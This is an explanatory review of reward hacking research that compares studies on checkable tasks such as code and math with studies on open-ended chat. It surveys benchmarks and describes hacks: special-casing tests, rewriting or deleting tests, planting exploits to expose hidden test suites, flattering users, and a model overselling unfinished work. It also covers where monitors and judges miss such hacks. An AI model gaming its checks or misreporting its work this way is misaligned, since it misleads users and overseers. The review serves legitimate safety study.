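# Do reward hacking findings from verifiable domains transfer to open-ended tasks?

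## Proxy rewards, gold signals and the two kinds of task

Reward hacking is a failure of AI training in which a model learns to raise its score without doing what its developers wanted the score to measure. In language models, researchers have studied it most closely on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can mark an answer right or wrong. People also use language models for conversation, advice and creative writing, which no program can mark this way. It is still unclear how far the results from mathematics and code apply to these open-ended tasks.

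Suppose a developer asks a coding model for a function that sorts lists, and scores the function by running it on five test lists. The model writes code that recognises those five lists and returns a stored answer for each, a trick known as special-casing the tests. Every test passes, but the function cannot sort. Now suppose a user asks a chat model for its opinion of a flawed business plan. The model praises the plan, and the pleased user rates the reply highly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes both scores as proxies. Passing unit tests is a proxy for working code, and user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation.

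### How a score changes a model

A language model samples each word or word fragment from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different responses. Reinforcement learning uses this variety. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives the response a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps. The procedure doesn't specify how the policy should earn its score, so if the five-list trick scores as well as a real sorting function, the algorithm will reinforce whichever one the policy happens to write.

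Many recent experiments on reward hacking use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and GRPO compares their scores. Responses that score above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely, by an amount that depends on how widely the group's scores vary. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used groups of 16 to train DeepSeek-R1, a model for mathematics, code and general use.

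Training therefore reinforces a trick most strongly when honest attempts fail. If seven of eight attempts at a hard programming problem fail and the eighth passes by special-casing the tests, training reinforces only the eighth. On an easy problem that most attempts solve, the same trick scores only slightly above the average. Comparing each response with the average for its prompt also makes some scoring errors harmless. If a scorer overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, the excess cancels out and doesn't affect training. Adding points for praise does affect training, because some responses contain more praise than others.

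### Where the score comes from

The score can come from a program or an answer key. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a training recipe for open language models, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A response earns a fixed reward if it passes the check and nothing otherwise. For school mathematics, the program extracts the final number and compares it with the key. For competition programming, Guo and colleagues ran the model's code against a set of test cases.

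The reward can also come from a reward model, a second model that developers train on preference data, usually pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. The reward model learns to predict those choices and gives any new response a single number. Sometimes another model compares the responses instead of a person. For DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness score, Guo and colleagues used an earlier DeepSeek model. They ran each comparison four times with the order shuffled, and kept preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, so that neither position nor length would determine the result.

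Finally, developers can use an LLM judge, a language model that they prompt or train to grade responses directly. Some judges give an overall verdict, while others work through a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Because the points add up, a response can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost points on easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. A rubric for the business plan might include "identifies the main risk", "uses clear headings" and "is encouraging". A flattering reply with clear headings would meet the last two criteria even if it missed the main risk.

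Each of these sources loses information, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes as a kind of compression. A reward model reduces many human values to one number, and an AI judge passes on its own blind spots. When a program checks only final answers, a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a proper derivation.

A task is checkable if a program can mark its answers right or wrong, even if that program isn't used in training, and open-ended if no such program exists. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with an LLM judge as the only source of reward. They kept a rule-based answer checker hidden from the model and used it for measurement. The task was therefore checkable and the researchers always knew the right answer, although the use of a judge makes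 the experiment look relevant to chat. Such results show how policies exploit judges, but not whether anyone would notice the exploitation on a task without an answer key.

Many prompts combine the two kinds of task. *Tulu 3* used almost 15,000 instruction-following prompts with constraints that a program can verify. A request for a sympathetic letter of under 200 words has a checkable length requirement and an open-ended requirement for sympathy. A reward based only on length doesn't measure the sympathy.

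Developers already treat the two kinds of task differently. Guo and colleagues did not use neural reward models for reasoning problems because they had found such models prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. For general conversation they had no rule-based alternative, so they used preference-based rewards, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage. They cite writing as a task for which it is hard to build a reliable reward.

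### Why hacking needs a second measure

The proxy reward is the score that training pushes up. As the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes, all reward functions are proxies when there is no verifiable signal. The five test lists are also a proxy, even though a program applies them. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists bolder methods that coding models have used to pass tests: overwriting the tests, deleting the assertions inside them, and patching the function that computes the score.

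A gold signal is a more trusted measure of quality that the policy does not train on. Researchers use it to tell real improvement from hacking. For the sorting function, a gold signal could be its performance on a hundred lists that the developer never used in training.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal. Some researchers, however, use a stricter definition. *RubricArmor* (2026) follows an earlier formal account in which hacking occurs when a higher proxy reward lowers the true objective. The choice of definition affects which cases count. Suppose a model special-cases the tests on a problem that it could never have solved. Most people would call this hacking, and the looser definition covers it, but the stricter one does not because the model's true performance was already zero and could not fall.

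Overoptimization is the related pattern in measured scores, in which training or selection optimizes the proxy reward so strongly that the gold signal stops rising or starts to fall. The standard demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the smaller ones. As the policies moved further from their starting model, as measured by KL divergence, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Overoptimization also occurs on checkable tasks. In the *Tulu 3* experiments with verifiable rewards, policies that moved further from their starting model tended to have lower average scores across a wide set of benchmarks.

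Without a gold signal, a developer can't detect reward hacking from the proxy reward alone, because it rises whether a model learns to sort or only to recognise five lists. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics and had two judges grade it on a separate set of medical questions during training. The score from the judge that also supplied the training reward rose to 72%, so a developer with only that judge would have seen steady progress. The score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined.

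Anyone who checks for reward hacking by reading the outputs is acting as an informal gold signal. This is true of a programmer who opens the file and spots the stored answers, and of a friend who reads the chat and says that the business plan will lose money. The friend has a harder job because the programmer can settle any doubt by running the function on a new list.

### Four grades of gold signal

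The most mechanical gold signal is a hidden program check, such as extra tests that the policy never trains on. These checks catch special-casing very well because stored answers fail on new inputs. They can still miss bugs that no test covers, and they work only while they stay hidden. Rogero reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol planting exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden test suite.

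The next kind of signal is a reference answer with a matcher, a program that checks whether the policy's answer agrees with the reference. Lyu and colleagues compared their matcher with a blind manual audit, and the two agreed on 195 of 200 responses. In the other five, the policy had given the correct answer but had not put it in the box that the matcher reads. Errors like these are rare and only lower the score, but they could make a policy that gradually stopped using the box appear to be getting worse at mathematics. When the matcher is a language model, it can also accept wrong answers. One of the judges in the same study accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems.

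Neither of these exists for the business plan, so studies of open-ended tasks mostly use a stronger judge or a panel of judges instead. Yang and colleagues trained against GPT-4o mini and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The stronger judge cost twenty times as much, so they could afford it only for periodic checks. They say that it "is not ground truth" and base their argument on the shape of the curves. A fixed bias in the gold judge would shift its whole curve up or down by a constant, so it could not make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises.

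This is a good argument for trusting a divergence when one appears, but it has less force when the curves agree. Yang and colleagues concede that a gold judge's errors might change as the policy changes, and flattery could plausibly cause this. If both judges give extra credit for praise, a policy that learns to praise more will raise both scores, and the result will look like an improvement.

A panel of judges from different developers depends less on any one judge's quirks. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counted a training judge's credit as wrong only when all three rejected it, so their figures for hacking are lower bounds. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 against human graders on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. Human graders agree with one another about as well. But a panel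 that applies a rubric still misses whatever the rubric leaves out.

"Gold" describes a judge's role in these studies, so the same model can be the gold judge in one experiment and a training judge in another. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as its gold-standard judge. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same model as the better of their two training judges. Of the criteria that gpt-oss-120b newly credited as training went on, their panel unanimously rejected 15 to 21% in medicine and 19 to 28% in science. The tasks differ, so these rates do not transfer directly, but a policy that gpt-oss-120b scores well might score less well with a stronger panel.

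The last grade is a sample of human raters. Chat models are made for people, so human opinion has an authority that no judge model can match. It is also expensive, and Gao and colleagues used a model instead because they needed many measurements of small effects, each of which would have taken a large number of labels. Raters also disagree and get tired, and a policy can fool them. Rogero recounts an early robotics case in which a simulated claw learned to hover in front of a ball so that a human observer believed it had grabbed the ball. Flattery is a more basic problem. If people enjoy praise, they will favour it both in the preference data that trained the reward model and in the later ratings meant to check the result.

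### Four claims about transfer

Researchers who apply findings about special-casing to flattery could be making any of several claims.

Someone who says that reward hacking findings transfer to open-ended tasks might mean one of three things. The first is that hacking develops the same way, with flattery appearing, growing and lowering true quality during training much as special-casing does in code. The second is that the warning signs transfer. Coding models in training have written out plans to cheat in their reasoning notes, where developers can search for them. A chat model that flatters may write nothing of the kind, since agreeing with the user can pass for ordinary politeness. The third is that the remedies transfer. Making tests harder to exploit reduces hacking in code, but the equivalent step for an opinion on a business plan is not obvious.

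These claims can fail separately. Flattery could follow the same curve as special-casing and still not show up in the reasoning notes. A remedy that changes the training algorithm might transfer even if hacking develops quite differently in the two kinds of task.

All three are claims about research findings. Whether a model that has learned to special-case tests will also flatter users is a separate question, about the transfer of behaviour. Neither kind of transfer implies the other. Findings might transfer without the behaviour if a coding model never flatters anyone, but a chat model from a separate training run learns flattery along the same curve. A coding model might also learn a general tendency to please its grader and bring it into conversation, where what researchers know about detecting special-casing doesn't help them detect it.

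Reward hacking does not spread reliably even within code. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The lab found it harder than expected to produce hacking in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models through reinforcement learning, and suspects that these models tend not to generalise hacking from one problem to another. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised it much more readily.

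The two kinds of transfer also require different experiments. Researchers can test whether a habit spreads by training a model on code and then examining how it behaves in conversation. To test whether a finding also holds for open-ended tasks, they need to train a model on such a task and observe how hacking develops, and the gold signal has to be a judge or a group of raters.

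## How often studies take their ground truth from checkable tasks

Two searches of recent preprints found no published count of reward hacking studies by task type and ground-truth signal, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest reviews sort the field in other ways. Wang and colleagues group hacks by what the policy exploits, from surface features such as length to the surrounding tools and tests. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, group earlier studies by how they detect hacking. *RH-Detect* (2026) comes closest to an inventory, merging parts of eleven public datasets into 92,761 examples, but it doesn't count studies. The "weakly plausible" verdict on reward hacking in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is based on only two studies.

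Papers also use "open-ended" in different senses, which makes it harder to count how many rely on checkable tasks. *RH-Detect* uses it to mean "not multiple choice", so the open-ended part of the benchmark includes a number puzzle that a program can mark. Roth and colleagues use it for environments full of tools and files. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) uses it for machine-learning tasks with a single numerical score. A count therefore has to classify tasks by whether a program could mark the answer, regardless of what the paper calls them.

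### How researchers identify hacks on checkable tasks

The most direct method is to run two programs, one that the policy can manipulate and one that it can't access. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) does this with a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that states the puzzle and the file that tests the answer. The proxy reward is based on whether the test file reports success. For the gold signal, a separate program checks the model's expression against the original numbers and target. A run that passes the first check but fails the second counts as a hack. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same puzzle and two rewards to study a different training method.

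*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) applies a similar idea to 154 hard programming contest problems. The agent sees most of the tests in a file it can edit, and the researchers hold back up to ten others. They also flag any edits to the test files and have LLM judges read the code. In their most thorough scheme, a person reviews every case that any of these methods flags.

Prasad and colleagues have agents build predictive models for three artificial datasets, each with a deliberate flaw that agents can exploit to raise their score on a public test set but not on a hidden one. In one dataset the labels are coin flips, so an honest agent can only report that the data contain nothing to learn.

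*ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters coding problems so that their tests contradict the instructions. A solution that follows the instructions can't pass, so every pass is a hack, and the benchmark can detect hacks without a second test set.

Another approach is to plant opportunities to cheat and record when the agent takes them. Roth and colleagues added a simulated file system to 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship. In some games a file contains the answer, and the software records a hack whenever the agent opens it. A follow-up, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), does the same for 89 command-line tasks. It puts each task's solution and tests in a folder with a notice not to explore it, and a monitor logs every access.

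*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents multi-step data and programming tasks without planting exploits. The workspace resembles those in public benchmarks, where agents can often access useful files. In one task, the agent must search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers, but a metadata file in a neighbouring folder already lists them. A grader that the agent cannot access recomputes the correct results, and fixed rules scan the agent's commands for exploits.

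Other studies depend on reading what the agent did. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 tasks from large projects such as the Linux kernel, removed every trace of the real fix from the environment, and then looked in the agents' records for attempts to find it anyway. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, had three software engineers check the labels on artificial coding transcripts. Of the 517 transcripts in the final set, 268 contain a hack.

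Roth and colleagues describe two earlier studies as combining human inspection with LLM judges. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) covered AI research and other tasks. *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, 2025) had models play chess with access to the game's code.

### How researchers identify hacks on open-ended tasks

Gabor and colleagues trace what may be the first story of a program cheating on a programming test to a 2013 talk. In that story, an algorithm that had to sort a list returned an empty one, because the checker tested only whether the output was in order. But the standard measurements of overoptimization in language models did not come from programming. The 2022 scaling study by Gao and colleagues used open-ended prompts, and all the coding benchmarks above date from 2025 and 2026.

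Later studies of open-ended tasks, including those by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, have mostly kept the 2022 design, with a stronger model or a panel of models as the gold signal. *HARVE* (2026), which tries to make reward models more robust, uses pairs of answers matched in length and tone, where one answer is sound and the other contains a single kind of hack.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) based their ground truth on real human replies rather than on a program or a judge. They trained a small model to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using an LLM judge to reward replies that resembled what the person had really said and included the same information. They then measured the probability the trained model assigned to the real reply. They also asked two annotators to choose between the real reply and the model's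 without knowing which was which.

Judge scores rose throughout training, but the average log-probability of the real replies fell from -3.56 to -4.4, and to -10.2 when the model could reason before replying. The annotators preferred the untrained model's reply to the real one 36.5% of the time, but never preferred a reply from the models trained against the judge. A change of style alone could make the real replies less probable, but the annotators' choices point the same way, which makes the finding fairly convincing for this task. The method needs a record of what a person actually said next, so it can't be applied to tasks like giving an opinion on a business plan, where there is no record of the right answer.

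The study by Lyu and colleagues has features of both groups, because they trained against an LLM judge on mathematics problems. Their ground truth came from a program, so the study is counted with those that used checkable tasks.

### Twenty studies compared

The table lists 20 studies that have an identifiable gold signal. Each study measures reward hacking or overoptimization in language models, or builds data or methods for detecting it. The last column shows whether people rated or audited any outputs, including outputs used only to test an automatic measure. The first 14 rows cover studies of checkable tasks, and the last six cover studies of open-ended tasks.

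| Study | Task | Proxy reward | Gold signal | Human ratings or audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3*, 2024 | Mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints | Program check | Average score on a wide set of benchmarks | None known |
| METR, 2025 | AI research tasks | Task score | Human inspection and LLM judges | Yes |
| Bondarenko and colleagues, 2025 | Chess with access to the game's code | Winning the game | Human inspection and an LLM judge | Yes |
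| *ImpossibleBench*, 2025 | Coding problems with contradictory tests | Passing the tests | Any pass is a hack | None known |
| Deshpande and colleagues, 2026 | Artificial coding transcripts | None | Labels checked by engineers | Yes |
| Khalifa and colleagues, 2026 | Number puzzle in code files | Test file reports success | Separate program | None known |
| *Right in the Right Way*, 2026 | The same number puzzle | Test file reports success | Separate program | None known |
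| Gabor and colleagues, 2026 | Contest programming | Visible tests | Hidden tests, edit detection, LLM judges and human review | Yes |
| Thaman, 2026 | Multi-step data and programming jobs | Submission checks | Hidden recomputation and rules applied to logs | Yes |
| Roth and colleagues, 2026 | Text games | Winning the game | Record of planted hacks | None known |
| Roth and colleagues, 2026 | Command-line tasks | Task's own tests | Record of access to planted files | None known |
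| Prasad and colleagues, 2026 | Predictive models for artificial data | Public test score | Hidden test score, weighed by LLM judges | Yes |
| Gui, 2026 | Tasks in large code repositories | Hidden tests | Records of agents' commands | None known |
| Lyu and colleagues, 2026 | Mathematics with whole-number answers | LLM judge | Hidden answer checker | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | Open-ended prompts | Smaller reward models | Larger reward model | None known |
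| Gandhi and colleagues, 2026 | Everyday conversation | LLM judge | Probability of real replies and human choices | Yes |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026 | Medical and science questions | LLM judge with a rubric | Panel of three LLM judges | Yes, to test the panel's members |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | Medical questions | LLM judge with a rubric | Stronger LLM judge | None known |
| *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, 2026 | Tasks without a checkable answer | LLM judges | Stronger LLM judge | None known |
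| *HARVE*, 2026 | Answers in professional fields | Reward models | Reviewed pairs of sound and hacked answers | None known |

These 20 studies are a convenience sample. The search for them began with coding benchmarks, so the ratio of 14 to six is not an estimate of the balance in the field. The table also leaves out studies that would probably qualify, including SpecBench, which tests agents on long programming jobs, CATCH, which builds loopholes into coding environments for reinforcement learning, and CHERRL, which injects known biases into judges that use rubrics.

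Researchers' descriptions of their own field are better evidence that research leans on checkable tasks. Khalifa and colleagues write that recent work has focused on coding agents and the deployment of leading models. Gandhi and colleagues say that recent training research in general has concentrated on mathematics and code. Rogero's report cites a set of real coding sessions as its evidence of cheating outside tests, in "user chats".

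The table also shows that a checkable answer doesn't always settle whether a model cheated. For example, a correct repair to the Linux kernel passes its tests whether the agent worked it out or copied it. In eight of the 14 studies of checkable tasks, a program alone determines whether the model cheated. The other six rely at least partly on reading code, transcripts or records of commands.

In this sample, direct human judgement is scarcest on open-ended tasks, where no program can replace it. People rated or audited outputs in at least nine studies, and seven of those nine used checkable tasks. Among the six open-ended studies, only the one by Gandhi and colleagues is known to use human ratings of a trained policy's replies as a gold signal, with two annotators and 100 samples.

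### Why researchers choose checkable tasks

The most obvious reason studies use checkable tasks is that human grading takes too much time and money. Lyu and colleagues tested their policy on 200 answers every ten steps, for 300 steps, in each of 36 main runs, which comes to more than 200,000 answers. A person reading one a minute would need about 3,600 hours, while the whole project, including training, took about 242 hours of GPU computing. They could have people audit only small samples. Roth and colleagues collected 2,225 records of agents at work in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* for about $2,500, and their monitor scored the runs without anyone reading them.

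Exact labels also let researchers detect small changes. Lyu and colleagues date the onset of hacking to the point where the exploit rate rises by at least five percentage points and stays there at the next check. On 200 answers, that is ten more exploits. A gold judge that mislabeled one answer in ten would make about 20 errors on the same set, and if its errors shifted during training, they could hide the onset or produce a false one.

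Program checks are also easy to repeat. *Right in the Right Way* could reuse *Countdown-Code* because the rule for a correct answer is a few lines of code. To repeat a study based on human ratings, researchers have to recruit new raters, who may have different tastes. A study that relies on a commercial judge model is also hard to repeat once the company changes or withdraws the model.

Studying reward hacking takes more than a checkable answer. Khalifa and colleagues explain that they needed a task in which the proxy reward can differ from the true reward, but the true reward is still exact and easy to compute. Ordinary mathematics training fails the first condition because matching the answer key is nearly the same as being right. The large coding environments in which companies train their models fail the second because judging what an agent really achieved there takes considerable effort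 and judgement. Researchers therefore tend to start with an exact task and add a loophole, so the hack they study is partly of their own design.

How developers train models also matters. Gui notes that reinforcement learning on software tasks scales because it needs no human judgement. If companies do much of their training on tasks where tests supply the reward, it makes sense to look there for models that exploit tests.

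### What a program check misses

A study that detects hacks with a program will miss any that leave no trace in its records. Roth and colleagues describe their terminal benchmark as "sound but not complete". Every alarm reflects a real access to a planted file, but an agent that cheats in another way is counted as honest. They call their rates a lower bound, and Thaman says the same of his. He checked 50 runs that his rules had flagged and 50 that they had not, and found three false positives and no missed hacks. He warns, however, that future models may find exploits that no current rule covers.

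Hidden tests have the same weakness. Gabor and colleagues found that about a fifth of the programs Claude Code wrote for clearly specified problems were heuristic solutions. One type handles small inputs correctly and returns a fixed guess for large ones. Three of these programs passed all the tests, including the hidden ones. An LLM judge that read the code recognised hacks better than the hidden tests did.

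The choice of trap affects the results even within programming. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on two of the other benchmarks. All four cheated on 78 to 100% of the *ImpossibleBench* tasks and on at most 2% of the *EvilGenie* problems. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cheated most often of the four on the terminal tasks and least often on *ImpossibleBench*. Because these two coding benchmarks rank the models differently, neither is likely to predict which model flatters most.

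Traps can also inflate the measured rate of hacking. Gabor and colleagues deliberately gave their agents many chances to cheat, and they say some of the hacks in *ImpossibleBench* were arguably desirable because the agent was correcting a faulty test. Roth and colleagues concede that an agent may open a planted file out of curiosity. Rates on these benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to rates in chat, because the benchmarks miss rare, subtle hacks and the bait may make obvious ones more common.

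Researchers can also lose subtle hacks when they filter a dataset for reliable labels. The engineers who reviewed transcripts for Deshpande and colleagues accepted about 81% of them, and they rejected more in subjective categories, such as making code look simpler than it is to meet a threshold. The finished dataset therefore contains fewer of the hacks that people find hard to agree on, which are the ones that most resemble flattery or padding. Two judges similarly differed on Prasad and colleagues' coin-flip dataset, where one classed 11.7% of runs as hacking and the other 21.0%.

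People can notice a hack in an open-ended task without a program check if the hack is strange enough. Rogero reports that OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona, and that it gave higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The trained models began to mention goblins, which was hard for users to miss. If the reward model had instead favoured slightly too much praise, each reply would have looked normal on its own.

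Several authors acknowledge these limits. Gabor and colleagues say that contest programming may not represent other domains, and that hacks are probably easier to detect there than in larger projects. Lyu and colleagues note that their evidence comes from one small policy and 14 known types of exploit. Roth and colleagues object that earlier benchmarks usually stick to one fixed task, and they want to extend their own method to coding and web agents. That would broaden the range of tasks, but the study would still cover only hacks that software can log.

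Some subjects don't allow such an extension. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examines whether training teaches models to invent references. The paper considers planting a detectable exploit, as Roth and colleagues do, but concludes that this can't be done, which it attributes to "a property of the object rather than a shortfall of effort". The closest substitute it finds is asking about real but obscure works, which changes what an honest answer looks like but still provides no program that can identify a hack.

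## Three views on whether the findings carry over

No program can identify a hack on open-ended tasks, so researchers have to decide how much to infer from findings in mathematics and code. Some treat reward hacking as one mechanism that works the same way on every task. Others think that open-ended tasks pose a different kind of problem. A third group takes a middle position, that tasks differ by degree in how reliably they can be checked and that even mathematics and code have unreliable checks. Few of these researchers write about transfer directly, and most of their work only implies a position.

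### One mechanism for every task

Wang and colleagues at Fudan University make the fullest case for a single mechanism, in a theory they call the proxy compression hypothesis. They observe that the value of a response depends on many features, including truthfulness, tone and safety, and that nobody can measure them all. Any practical reward captures only some of these features, so it gives the same score to responses that differ in value, as when the five tests give the same score to code that sorts and code that returns stored answers. A judge can likewise give the same score to a candid reply and a flattering one.

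Training then pushes the policy towards the easiest way to score well. Lengthening a reply is easier than improving its reasoning, so if both raise the score, the policy will tend to write longer replies. Wang and colleagues call this optimization amplification and expect it to get worse as models become more capable. They also argue that policies and evaluators adapt to each other during training, which often preserves their blind spots.

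Shortcuts in code can take much less computation than honest work. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, attempted exploits used between 5% and 45% as many tokens (words or word fragments) as honest attempts at the same task.

If these premises hold, sources of reward differ only in what they leave out. A reward model trained on human preferences may reward an authoritative tone because raters tended to approve of it. A program that checks only final answers can reward invented reasoning, so Wang and colleagues also reject the common assumption that RLVR resists hacking because its rewards are objective.

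They sort hacks into four levels and expect models to move up them as they become more capable:

- At the feature level, a policy exaggerates surface traits such as length, politeness or agreement with the user.
- At the representation level, it finds a shortcut through the task itself, such as a memorised pattern or fabricated reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.
- At the evaluator level, it exploits the weaknesses of a particular judge or reward model, for example by concealing errors.
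- At the environment level, it changes whatever produces the score, by rewriting tests or tampering with logs.

Part of the theory's appeal is its breadth, since it also covers shortcuts that models learn without reinforcement learning. Rogero describes image models, trained on labelled examples, that learned to identify pneumonia by recognising scans from hospitals where the disease was more common. They performed much worse on unfamiliar scans.

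But a theory that fits chest scans, flattery and rewritten tests equally well is little help in predicting when each will appear or how fast it will grow. The four levels also give some reason to expect differences between tasks. Wang and colleagues associate the feature level with training on preferences, and the environment level with coding agents and robots. A chat model that can only write text has no test file to rewrite, so many of the best-measured hacks in code belong to a level that ordinary conversation doesn't have.

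There is also a problem with the premise that training amplifies whatever the reward leaves out. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied false positives, which occur when a verifier (the program or judge that applies the check during training) accepts a wrong response. They begin with an ideal case. Many training methods penalise a policy for moving away from its starting model. In the exact solution to that trade-off, the probability of a response y is proportional to

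p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is its probability before training, r(y) is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. All accepted responses earn the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose the starting policy writes nine real sorting functions for every lookup table that passes the tests. The ideal trained policy will keep that ratio. It will pass more often, but cheats will make up the same share of its passes.

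Real training only approximates this ideal. To see what happens in practice, Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer, so its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, never changed. The researchers varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer.

Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. Training with GRPO cut that share by about 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer, but raised it by about 66 points when all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer.

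The effect occurs because the network uses the same weights for every problem. When an answer is accepted on one problem, the network becomes more likely to give it on the others, and when it is rejected, less likely. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network.

This is a very small experiment with planted errors. Under a different training set-up, results for the fully shared answer varied widely between runs, and Li and colleagues have not tested the idea on a full-sized language model. Still, it shows that a gap in the reward isn't enough to make hacking grow, because growth also depends on how many prompts the same trick earns reward on.

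### A difference in kind

The main reason to think that open-ended tasks differ in kind is that they have no independent truth to settle a dispute, whereas a dispute over a sorting function can be settled by running it on a new list. Flaws in open-ended work are also mixed in with real quality. A single paragraph of a reply can give sound advice while overpraising the plan and playing down its main risk. If the judge, the raters and the researchers all miss the same flaw, they can mistake the hack for progress.

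Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, offers evidence for this view from daily use. Greenblatt reports that models oversell their work, downplay problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He sees this mostly on large or difficult tasks and on work that a program can't easily check. He finds that models hardly seem to try on conceptual and written work that is very hard to check.

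In one case Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert some code to an asynchronous design, which would have let him interrupt the program while it ran. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program calling the old ones. The existing tests still passed, because the code they tested had not changed. The model's summary described this as an "additive approach" that preserved backward compatibility. The model said that it had not done the conversion, but only after Greenblatt asked directly.

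Greenblatt thinks the main cause is the way companies grade hard-to-check work in training. If a grader can't tell whether the difficult part of a task is missing, a policy scores higher by skipping that part without saying so than by attempting it and visibly failing. He calls the result "apparent-success-seeking". He doubts it is a deliberate plan and suspects it is a jumble of habits that happened to score well.

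His experience with AI reviewers supports the worry that hacks can go undetected by every evaluator. A second model often assesses the work fairly. But some write-ups convinced reviewers that failed work had succeeded, occasionally even after he had told the reviewer to look for that kind of cheating. Runs that involved cheating also tended to accomplish less while looking better, so a reviewer's opinion could be a poor measure of progress.

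Greenblatt describes two possible futures. In "Hackistan", models cheat flagrantly, and people can usually detect it afterwards. In "Slopolis", models produce polished but poor work in fields where nobody can easily judge it. Special-casing a test is a Hackistan problem, while flattery about a business plan is closer to Slopolis. At the start of 2025 Greenblatt expected something like Hackistan, but he now thinks Slopolis is more likely around the time AI takes over AI research.

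Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a similar near-term danger from models that "only try to perform well in ways that can be checked". An earlier online post, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, had noted by April 2025 that most public evidence of reward hacking came from programming. It suggested that companies may have done more reinforcement learning on code than on anything else, or that models may have been hacking in many other settings without anyone discussing it. The second explanation would fit the idea that hacks on open-ended tasks are hard to see.

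Greenblatt acknowledges limits to his evidence, which comes mostly from two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He often gives them very hard tasks and lets them run for long periods without supervision, which most users don't do. He expects far fewer problems when someone works closely with a model on ordinary software. He also says that he can't always tell misaligned behaviour from a lack of ability.

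He predicted how models would behave in April 2027 on work as demanding for them as his tasks are for current models. He thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about 45% likely that it would almost disappear. But he thought similar faults would very likely persist where experts disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it, and he expected subtler versions on tasks that are easier to check. Because he expected the behaviour to vary gradually across tasks, his essay only partly supports a difference in kind between them.

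Greenblatt's tasks are also unusually hard, both to do and to check. Difficulty alone seems to encourage hacking, even when a program does the grading. In the logic puzzles of *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, models took 458 shortcuts on the ten harder levels and 40 on the ten easier ones. Some of the overselling that he blames on poor grading could therefore happen because the models are stuck.

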